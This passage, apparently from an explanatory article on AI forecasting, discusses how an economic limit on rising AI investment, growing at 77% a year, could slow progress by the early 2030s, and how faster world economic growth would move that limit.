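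A forecaster can use this limit to check any prediction that relies on rising investment. If AI has improved mainly because companies spent 77% more each year, that source of progress will weaken by the early 2030s at the latest. But the limit applies only to spending, so better algorithms and cheaper chips could keep improving AI on a constant budget. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

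The limit would also move if AI made the world economy grow faster. If world output grew by 30% a year instead of 5%, the companies' share would take about seven years to reach 5%, and they would then be spending about $38 trillion a year.
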